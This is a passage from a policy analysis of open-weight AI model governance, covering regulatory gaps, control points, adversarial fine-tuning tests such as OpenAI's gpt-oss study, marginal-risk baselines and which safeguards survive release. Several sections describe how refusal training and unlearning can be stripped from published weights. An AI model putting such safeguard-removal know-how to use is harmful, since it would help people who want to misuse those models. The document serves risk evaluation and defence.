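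| China's 2023 measures | No assessment for weights without a service | Partly chosen | Express exclusion of non-public development, but no mention of weights |
| State frontier laws | Possibly no new report when weights follow a hosted launch | Drafting | "Deployment" includes copying and modification, and nobody gave a reason for the gap |

China is the hardest case. The CAC's April 2023 draft did not exclude developers that don't serve the public, and would have required an assessment from every provider. The final measures excluded those developers and required the assessment only for services that could influence public opinion. The regulators clearly decided to exempt research and internal use, but that doesn't show they had considered a company publishing a powerful model for the whole world, which few Chinese companies were doing at the time.

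By July 2026 Chinese developers were publishing several of the strongest open-weight models, yet the CAC's newest rules still applied to services. The CAC could hardly have overlooked open weights by then. Either it accepts the gap, perhaps because openness serves China's industrial aims, or it thinks regulating the companies that run the models is enough. The second view is reasonable for political content, since most people in China will use an open model through an app whose provider has to file. Regulating those companies works much less well against cyberattacks, because an attacker can run the weights privately.

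Some differences follow from what a rule regulates, rather than from oversight or favouritism. A law that requires a chatbot to interrupt a long conversation regulates the conversation, so it would make little sense to impose that duty on someone who only published the weights. It then matters whether another rule covers the remaining danger.

### Is oversight of open weights futile?

Defenders of lighter rules usually argue that strict ones would achieve nothing. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would still download the model.

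Peng is right about what happens after publication, but futility at that stage makes a test before the upload more valuable.

A stronger version of the argument is that serious attackers may get an equivalent whatever the developer does, by stealing the weights, distilling a hosted model, buying API access through a middleman or waiting for a foreign release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each take a random time to find a substitute for a withheld AI model. If the attackers are usually faster, withholding gives them a period in which they have the capability and many defenders don't.

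The waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so a group that is still looking has the same chance of finding a substitute each month. If a group takes *m* years on average, the probability that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−t/m). In Commey's baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. These figures are assumptions that illustrate the argument. The table applies the formula to them and adds opportunistic attackers, who have no other route to the capability.

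| Time since the developer withheld the model | Sophisticated attackers still without it | Defenders still without it | Opportunistic attackers still without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% | Nearly all |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | Nearly all |
| 3 years | 6% | 12% | Nearly all |

After a year, withholding the model has denied it to more defenders than sophisticated attackers, which fits the futility argument. But it still denies the model to 39% of those attackers and to almost all the opportunists. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how much harm each group of attackers would do, how much the defenders would prevent, and how bad it would be to lose control of the weights permanently. When Commey varied these inputs, each of the four release policies compared, from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions, came out best for some values.

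The last column overstates the benefit of withholding a model when similar open models are on their way. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, so opportunists would soon get an equivalent from another developer. The argument that withholding is futile is therefore strong for a model that only matches what people can already download, but weak for one that is clearly ahead, which is the kind a government would most want evidence about.

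Governments test closed models and find the results useful because they give defenders a warning, even if well-funded attackers can always steal or imitate those models. The argument would also imply, wrongly, that such testing is futile against those attackers.

### The points of control that remain

Four groups are still within a regulator's reach.

| Who | What a rule could require | What it would miss |
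|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | Tests and a report before the upload | Developers in other countries |
| Repositories such as Hugging Face | A test report with each powerful model, and removal of banned ones | Private file-sharing and foreign sites |
| Cloud companies | Customer checks, and no service for banned models | Private hardware and foreign clouds |
| Public buyers | Test results as a condition of purchase | Anyone who doesn't sell to the government |

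The developer is the most valuable of these because it can act before copies exist. It is also the only one that can change the model itself.

Repositories can act on the copies they host, though they can't retrieve copies that users have already downloaded. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to accept reports of illegal content and decide what to do about them. Whether weights themselves can be illegal content is largely untested, but a model built to produce child sexual abuse material would be a likely candidate. China has gone further with app stores, which since September 2025 have had to ask whether an app generates AI content and check its labelling documents. A government could ask repositories for a similar check, for example that a model above a certain size comes with the results of a fine-tuning test. The repository would only have to confirm that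 someone had supplied the results, not judge them.

Cloud companies matter most for models as large as K3. The diffusion rule contained a small example of how to involve them. The Bureau warned them that training a controlled model for certain foreign-owned customers was a "red flag", and told them to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A customer that planned to publish the weights would not have needed a licence.

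A cloud company can also sell access to an open model, which gives it a host's usual controls even though it didn't train the model. China's measures put the duties on that company, but New York's law on frontier developers doesn't cover it, so a law that regulates services can sometimes cover an open model better than one that regulates developers. A cloud company that only rents out machines usually sees much less of what its customers do on them, so requiring it to monitor them would be far more intrusive.

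Governments can encourage testing through their own purchasing, without a new prohibition. If public hospitals and agencies bought only models with published test results, developers that wanted their business would have a reason to run the tests. This would do nothing directly about criminals, but everyone else could read the results.

These controls affect law-abiding users first, as Peng's objection implies. A company that obeys the law will stop using a banned model on the day the ban starts, while a criminal group may already have a copy. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun control, and that governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material knowing that offenders will ignore the law. The comparison with guns is loose because guns, unlike weights, can't be copied for free. Illegal images are a closer match, since they spread as easily as weights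 and removing them from ordinary sites still makes them harder to find. But those images have no legitimate use, whereas a capable open model may have thousands of legitimate users, including people who defend networks.

The objection is therefore a strong argument against removing a model already in wide use, unless the model is much more dangerous than the alternatives. It has little force against asking for a test report before the first upload, because a hospital that wants the model would wait a few weeks at most, and criminals could not download it in the meantime.

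## Testing capabilities before weights are published

A test report written before a model's weights are published is useful only if it covers what the model could do after outsiders modify it. The developer therefore has to estimate the capabilities of versions that don't exist yet, whereas a company that hosts its model can test it as customers will use it and retest it whenever the safeguards change.

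The result of a safety test can depend heavily on which version of a model is tested. OpenAI tested two versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, on long written questions about creating biological threats. The version intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer. A private copy, which OpenAI had trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology, beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports both results. It also notes that developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which on these questions would not have revealed any of the danger.

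Training a private copy in this way is an adversarial fine-tuning test. To produce or review one, it helps to work through six steps:

1. Name the attackers and their resources.
2. Choose the domains to test.
3. Test the model as released.
4. Run adversarial fine-tuning tests within a stated budget.
5. Compare the results with a threshold.
6. Record the uncertainty.

### Naming the attackers

A test budget is hard to interpret unless the developer says which attacker's resources it represents. In April 2026 Zhang surveyed the safety policies of 12 frontier developers and found that many left this vague. Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others referred to "well-resourced" actors without defining the term, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers for weapons or cyber risks. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish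 open weights, had largely not taken part in writing such policies.

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels. The last column of this table applies them to the attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | OpenAI's assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products | Makes breakthroughs in the field | Can retrain the weights, one level below the top |
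| Knowledge of the domain | None | Intuitive mastery | Can collect specialist data |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Not specified |
| Infrastructure | Public resources | Large purpose-built facilities | Strong training infrastructure; no mention of a laboratory |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $1 million to $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | Not specified |

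Two attackers who both sound "moderately capable" can require different tests. One of Zhang's examples is a lone graduate researcher with access to a university laboratory, months to work and less than $1,000. This person already knows the biology, so the test should measure how well the model helps with planning. The other is a five-person criminal group with up to $1 million and less than a week. The group doesn't know enough about its targets, so the test should measure whether the model can provide that knowledge.

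OpenAI's seven-figure budget is far above what most terrorists have spent. Zhang cites research which found that nearly all of 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. For an open release, it's also a mistake to base the budget on what the poorest attackers can spend, because richer ones can share their modified versions of the model.

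### Choosing domains and testing the released model

Developers usually test whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but these tests can miss the main danger of a particular model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines also count sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults as misuse, and for an open image generator these may matter far more than cyberattacks.

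The released version still needs testing, because most people will use it and because its scores are the baseline for measuring what fine-tuning adds. The most common error is mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability. A model that refuses every question can score zero even if it could have answered them, so the developer should report refusals separately from wrong answers. Outside reviewers asked OpenAI to do this for gpt-oss, and OpenAI did.

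### Fine-tuning within a budget

If a fine-tuned copy crosses the danger threshold, the developer knows that the model can be made dangerous. If the copy stays below the threshold, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out because of a small budget, poor training data or a badly chosen method.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that the results of tampering tests depend heavily on their settings. Safeguards that held against one form of tampering have failed against another, and most research has tested only fine-tuning, although other changes to a model can also impair its safety. There is no standard procedure, and testing every combination would cost too much. A reviewer can at least check that the training had an effect, for instance that refusals disappeared, general ability survived and practice scores rose. It's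 also reassuring if several methods reach roughly the same maximum performance.

The budget should cover the number of attempts as well as the training. If a model has a 1% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.99^k. That is 5% for five attempts, 11% for 12 and 63% for 100, so a tester who stops at five will report a much lower risk than one who continues to 100.

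Real attempts often fail for the same reason, which makes repetition less useful. Wallace and colleagues allow for this with the formula

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt and *α* reflects how closely the attempts resemble one another. If *α* is 0.5, then 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones, and the 63% falls to about 10%. Zhang suggests choosing the number of attempts to suit the attacker's time and money, and cites UK AISI's finding that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when testers let them process more text. Earlier tests with small allowances therefore probably underestimated what attackers could do.

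### Comparing the result with a threshold

Thresholds usually describe real-world harm, while most tests produce a score on a set of questions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. A set of questions can't measure that help directly, but a trial with novices comes closer. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. However, the trial tested the novices' knowledge, not whether they could do the laboratory work.

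The mismatch can lead testers to overestimate danger as well as underestimate it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that early tests that use few resources may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests don't confirm, and that a model may help with only some of the tasks an attacker must complete.

Small tests add statistical uncertainty. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 52 questions and a threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A model that answered 16 questions correctly would score 31%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 43%, so the model's true ability could be on either side of the threshold. A developer that reports only "below threshold" leaves out this uncertainty.

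### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues published the first prominent study of this kind in August 2025. OpenAI had already used the results in deciding to release gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release. The researchers assumed an attacker who could do substantial further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a near-final version of the model using OpenAI's own methods, which few attackers could match.

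OpenAI trained one copy of the model for biology, using specialist data and web browsing, and another for hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions. It left out AI self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because the model was far below the company's High capability threshold in that area and OpenAI thought fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

The main closed comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below High in both domains. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who had got round its safeguards. The open-weight comparisons were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The researchers didn't fine-tune these models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with them.

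### What the biology tests found

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | No clear difference |
| Multiple choice on hands-on know-how | 63% for an 80th-percentile expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
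| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for an 80th-percentile expert | Below | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned copy scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on know-how and did worse on the other three tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports o3 ahead on know-how too, probably because it used the release version of the model. The gap is so small that this discrepancy hardly matters.

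The biosecurity organisation SecureBio also worked with OpenAI on four tests. On average, the fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In a wider assessment that included manual red-teaming, SecureBio rated gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

The fine-tuned model could write expert-level answers about biological threats but still struggled to work out why an experiment had failed. A novice would need both kinds of help, so the pattern of scores is more informative than the average. OpenAI concluded that the model remained below High, though it acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download.

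### What the cyber tests found

Fine-tuning improved hacking performance much less. On the professional-level challenges, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, the improvement was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned copy scored 3 points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The study and the model card give conflicting accounts of whether hints helped.

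Wallace and colleagues attribute their small gain partly to the original model never refusing these tasks, which left no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned copy had web access but did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing found something useful in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Other ways of drawing out ability added at most four points.

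These results could mean that the model had reached its limit or that the testers' methods were weak. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because the model had already had extensive training in general problem-solving and several methods gave similarly small gains. But the study's training set contained no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws, which a serious attacker would want to find.

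Repeated attempts could also partly make up for a lack of skill. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts while searching open-source code in private, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

### Who checked the work

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain. The company also consulted SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, which evaluates frontier models. They saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and had a one-hour session with OpenAI's researchers.

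According to OpenAI, the outside reviewers made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created the test based on unpublished procedures. It rejected an urgent recommendation to use a stronger method of choosing among several of the model's attempts in every test. OpenAI had tried such methods in part of the study and expected little from repeating the rest with them.

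Review by outsiders provided considerably more scrutiny than a developer reviewing itself, and the published list of rejected advice is especially useful to a reviewer. But the outsiders mainly reviewed OpenAI's method. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning independently, and OpenAI made the final decision.

### What the study could not settle

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's capabilities, since their training sets were fairly small and their tools were simple. They also didn't try adding back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They suspected that this would bring no quick gains, because OpenAI's o4-mini had seen more biology data but did no better, though this indirect comparison is weaker evidence than running the test would be.

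Comparing the fine-tuned model with o3 creates another uncertainty. If o3 is below the High threshold, a model at roughly its level probably is too, but that depends on how far below the threshold o3 was, which the study doesn't measure. The margin in biology may have been thin, because OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High a month before releasing gpt-oss.

The result is also limited to the attackers and methods of 2025. The weights remain available as training techniques improve and computing gets cheaper, so the same budget may produce a more dangerous version in later years. The researchers expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High if progress continued.

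### Comparable tests in 2026

Published results from other developers are scarce. In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have had such tests reported before release. The paper predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so a reviewer needs to check the model card and technical report for each.

Outside tests provide only part of the missing evidence. The government assessment of K3 and Epoch AI's Firefox test of GLM-5.3 show the minimum those models can do, but an attacker with money for fine-tuning might get more out of them. A reviewer has good grounds to ask Z.AI for more evidence, since the company's own framework calls for judging open-weight models after fine-tuning.

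The gpt-oss result is poor evidence about these newer models. Even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss couldn't complete a simulated network attack unaided, whereas GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on a real browser. The case for a fine-tuning test is therefore stronger for the 2026 models than it was for gpt-oss, the one model that was given such a test.

### Guidance on designing the tests

The most detailed US government guidance is AI 800-1, a voluntary draft by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute issued the second version in January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March (NIST, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*). The draft was still active that August, according to a later update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024).

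The draft sets seven objectives for developers: identify the risks of misuse, plan for them, protect the model from theft, measure the risks, reduce them before release, monitor misuse afterwards, and disclose how they did all this. Monitoring and theft protection achieve little once the weights are public, so an open-weight developer has to rely more on the other objectives.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute also says that even a diligent developer may be unable to imitate an attacker accurately, because it may lack the attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge. Some realistic tests, such as trying to make a volatile substance, would also be too dangerous or unethical. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless substitutes for this reason. Information about weapons can also be closely guarded, so the institute's draft gives government agencies a role in studying the most sensitive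 risks in classified settings.

Zhang's main practical proposal is that developers describe their attackers before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial before they know its results. The model card would then explain how each test matched that description, an independent body would check it, and a public register would record the results with sensitive details removed.

The taxonomy, which began as a master's project, needs more testing. Its time levels combine data on two quite different things: how long terrorists plan attacks and how long hackers stay inside a network undetected. Registration also wouldn't stop a developer from choosing an attacker that its model could easily withstand, but it would prevent the developer from making that choice after seeing the scores.

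## Measuring the risk an open release adds

OpenAI's fine-tuning study estimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. To measure the risk the release added, an assessor also has to know what the same attacker could have done without gpt-oss. The difference is the release's marginal risk, which can be large or small for the same test score, depending on what gpt-oss is compared with.

### The six-step procedure

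Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a procedure based on threat modelling in computer security. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including how someone would carry it out, who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning the harm that people already do without open models.
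3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Give evidence of added risk, meaning what the open model lets attackers do beyond this.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including with open models of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third step can show that a result that looks alarming is minor. A model may write thousands of convincing phishing emails, but it adds little risk if the filters that catch human-written ones also catch these.

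Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite results.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | People alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
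| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Social media platforms can remove the images |
| Added risk | No known successful use of open models by attackers | Users can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and real cases have occurred |
| Ease of defence | Fairly good, since defenders can use the same tools | Poor, since many image models run on a phone or laptop |
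| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Result in 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

They also doubted that hosting would help much with the first threat. A request to find flaws in code isn't misuse in itself, so a host would struggle to tell an attacker from a programmer checking their own work.

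The low rating for software flaws needs to be redone. It rested partly on a lack of known cases, and Epoch AI has since shown that GLM-5.3 used public Firefox fixes to build working attacks. Although this was a test rather than a crime, an assessor could no longer leave the fourth step of the assessment almost empty.

Even a complete assessment doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and that it covers only known risks. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control.

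### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to check earlier research. They chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, the exception being a study of child sexual abuse material. Four of the six contained no evidence of added risk:

- A study of phishing didn't examine whether the emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems.
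- A study of disinformation showed that models make content cheaper to write, but not what it costs to distribute, which is probably the larger expense.
- A study of biological weapons didn't compare the model's help with information on the internet.
- A discussion of malware didn't compare open models with closed ones whose safeguards an attacker had bypassed.

Researchers disagreed sharply about open models partly because they had often examined different steps. The review covered only seven studies, some of which weren't designed to compare open models with anything else. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. Such a study also doesn't show that the risk is low, because nobody had made the comparison needed to measure it. In 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed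 models.

### How the baseline decides the answer

In a hypothetical test, 40% of novices complete a harmful task with help from a fine-tuned copy of a new open-weight model. If the rule allows a release to add no more than 5 percentage points to the success rate, whether this model passes depends on the baseline.

| What the novices would otherwise use | Success without the new model | Added by the new model | Result |
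|---|---|---|---|
| The internet, with no AI | 10% | 30 points | Fail |
| The best open-weight model already public | 36% | 4 points | Pass |
| A closed model through an API, with its safeguards working | 12% | 28 points | Fail |
| The same closed model, with its safeguards bypassed | 41% | −1 point | Pass |

The first baseline shows how much AI as a whole has helped the novices, and the second shows how much this release adds to what they can download. The two API rows compare open release with hosting, so they are the most relevant to whether a rule should require more evidence for one than for the other. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from all the alternatives, so it would have found no marginal risk in this example.

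*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate how much risk would exist without AI. This works for cyberattacks, which happened long before language models, but there is no comparable record for AI systems escaping human control.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend considering the API baseline partly so that nobody assumes a hosted model is safe. However, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model. In the example, if the host fixed the bypass a week after the assessment, the new model's added risk would rise from −1 point to 28, and its weights would already be public. A weakness in a hosted model should therefore count toward the baseline only if it is likely to last.

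Developers often don't make clear which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A reviewer who reads that a model poses "no significant marginal risk" should first find out which baseline the developer used.

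*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means far more deaths for a common danger, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as shark attacks.

### How small increases add up

Suppose 20% of people who attempt a harmful task succeed with the best open-weight model now available. Over the next few years, developers publish five stronger models, each raising the success rate by 3 percentage points. The rule compares each model with the one before it and allows an increase of up to 5 points, so all five pass. The last two columns show each model's result under two other rules.

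| Release | Success rate | Added since the previous release | Added since the start | 5-point limit from a fixed baseline | 10-point cumulative cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 3 points | 3 points | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 26% | 3 points | 6 points | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | 29% | 3 points | 9 points | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | 32% | 3 points | 12 points | Fail | Fail |
| 5 | 35% | 3 points | 15 points | Fail | Fail |

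Of every 1,000 people who attempt the task, 350 now succeed instead of 200, even though every developer followed the rule. A relative limit can allow a larger increase, since five releases that each raised the success rate by 15% of its previous level would double it.

Small increases are also hard to measure. If testers make 200 independent attempts with each model, a measured rise of 3 points has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 11. They would need about 3,200 attempts with each model to be reasonably sure that the rise was below 5 points. The total rise across all five releases is much easier to detect. With 200 attempts each on the starting model and the fifth release, the measured rise of 15 points would have a range of about 6 to 24, all of it over the limit.

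The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this a "boiling frog" problem. It said marginal risk is important for keeping measures proportionate, but that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as one approach to assessing open-weight models but don't recommend it as the standard. They call it complex in practice, because a release's effect depends on how people use the model afterwards, and repeat the warning that small increases in risk can compound. They also say that developers should not publish weights without evaluating the risks, using both the methods they would use for a closed model and extra tests that account for fine-tuning. A favourable comparison with an older model would therefore not be enough.

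### Remedies and their costs

With a fixed baseline, developers compare every new model with the same starting point, such as the tools available in 2023. This stops the drift, but it can block models whose release would add little risk. Suppose a foreign developer ignores the rule and publishes a model with a 35% success rate. A domestic model at 30% would still fail, although withholding it would protect few people and deprive researchers of it. Regulators could add the foreign model to the baseline, but the drift would then begin again.

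A fixed baseline also gets harder to measure against over time. Testers in 2030 may struggle to find novices who have never used AI, and the test questions may have leaked into training data by then.

A cumulative cap keeps the limit on each release and adds a limit on the total risk from all releases. Some public body would have to keep the running total, because no developer can test everyone else's models. The cap also favours whoever publishes early. The developer of the fourth release in the example adds the same 3 points as the developer of the first, but can't publish because earlier releases have used up the allowance. Developers who expected this might rush their releases.

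A third option is to cap the total risk, such as by banning the publication of any model with which more than 30% of novices succeed. Every developer would face the same limit regardless of who releases first, but governments would have to agree on a tolerable level of risk and find a test that reflects real harm. The EU's Code of Practice takes a more modest approach. It accepts a model as a reference only if the model predates the Code or has passed a full assessment, which makes long chains of comparisons harder.

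### The model of who is delayed

Marginal risk also differs between groups of people. Commey's mathematical model of withholding treats them separately and has four kinds of input:

- how quickly sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders find a substitute for the withheld model
- how useful the model is to each group
- how much harm opportunistic attackers would do if anyone could download the model
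- the other benefits of release, and the cost of never being able to recall the weights.

Release adds capability for a group only if the group would otherwise still be without it. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year and the model's usefulness to it is *q*, the expected capability that release adds by year *t* is

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative values make the model slightly more useful to attackers than to defenders, but attackers also find substitutes faster.

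| Group | Usefulness (*q*) | Rate (λ) | Added by 6 months | Added by 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Defenders | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

An open release helps attackers more at first and defenders more after about seven months. Two reviewers with the same data could therefore disagree about who gains more if one looks six months ahead and the other looks a year ahead. Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full value at either date.

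In Commey's model, withholding weights gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Opportunistic misuse or the permanence of release can outweigh that advantage.

The study compares four policies: keeping control of the model, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it immediately with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions. With the illustrative values, early access for defenders ranks first and immediate release with safeguards is a close second. The best period of early access is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

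Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the range of values Commey chose for each input, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

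Several assumptions limit the model. It treats access as all or nothing, and its baseline lets everyone use published weights at once. It also treats attackers and defenders as finding substitutes independently, which is doubtful when the most likely substitute is another company's open-weight release. Such a release would reach both groups on the same day and remove much of the attackers' advantage.

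None of the model's values come from data. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute, how long defenders need to turn access into working protection, and how often hosts block legitimate security work. UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months doesn't provide these measurements, because it compares release dates rather than how long a particular group needs to find a substitute. The model is therefore useful for deciding what evidence to collect, but it can't show whether a given developer should publish.

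### Is marginal risk the right standard?

The basic argument for using marginal risk is that a release decision should depend on what it changes, and blocking a model changes little if criminals can already download an equally dangerous one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, add that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare for good statistics. They think the approach is generally sensible but have doubts about using competitors' models as the baseline.

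European transport regulators similarly require that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, while earlier open-weight models remain available after a new one is released.

Tse and colleagues would use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. A release more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one about as capable would get standard tests, and one much less capable would get simplified tests. This would save effort on weak models. However, the best closed models keep improving, so a model that needed an audit one year could qualify for simplified tests a year or two later despite being just as dangerous. Also, if closed models' safeguards work, those models are a poor guide to what attackers can already do.

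Critics object that any developer can use the marginal-risk standard to excuse itself. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that the standard justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The discussion below the post gives the example of three developers that are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Any two of them create a 96% risk, so the third adds only about 3 percentage points. Each developer could truthfully say that it adds this little, even though the total risk is over 99%.

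Some companies have written a version of this reasoning into their policies. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's, for example, lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a lower score for a similar provision.

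Williams and colleagues fear that the least responsible developer would set the standard for everyone. They also question whether a second dangerous model adds no risk. For misuse, that would be true only if attackers knew about the first model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both together. The second condition can fail for a model like Kimi K3, which Moonshot recommends running on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). A model with the same test scores that ran on a laptop would add a good deal of risk, but comparing scores would not reveal it.

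The standard rewards the first developer to release only if enforcement is incomplete. If every developer had to pass the test, the first model at a new level of danger would face the hardest comparison and later models an easier one, so going first would be a disadvantage. But a developer that can publish without passing, for example because it is in another country, can win users while more cautious companies wait. Its release also makes the test easier for every later model, including its own next one.

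Relaxing a standard because a competitor has done so is also riskier for an open release than for a hosted one, because the developer can't recall the weights if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

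## Judging safeguards and choosing between staged and full release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer deciding whether to publish should count only the safeguards that will still work afterwards, which can exclude most of them. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.AI said in August 2026 that it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the weights, which Z.AI published two weeks later.

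### Which safeguards survive publication

| Safeguard | Where it operates | After publication | Evidence of durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Host's servers | Gone, unless another host adds its own | Downloaders can leave them out |
| Monitoring and account checks | Host's servers | Gone, unless another host adds its own | Downloaders can leave them out |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Present but removable | A small number of harmful examples can undo it |
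| Unlearning (training a model to forget dangerous knowledge) | In the weights | Present but often removable | Leading methods have failed after training on as few as ten examples |
| Tamper-resistant training | In the weights | Present, with uncertain strength | Promising, but hard to achieve robustly |
| Filtered training data | In the weights | The model never learned the material | Strong in some studies, ineffective in gpt-oss |
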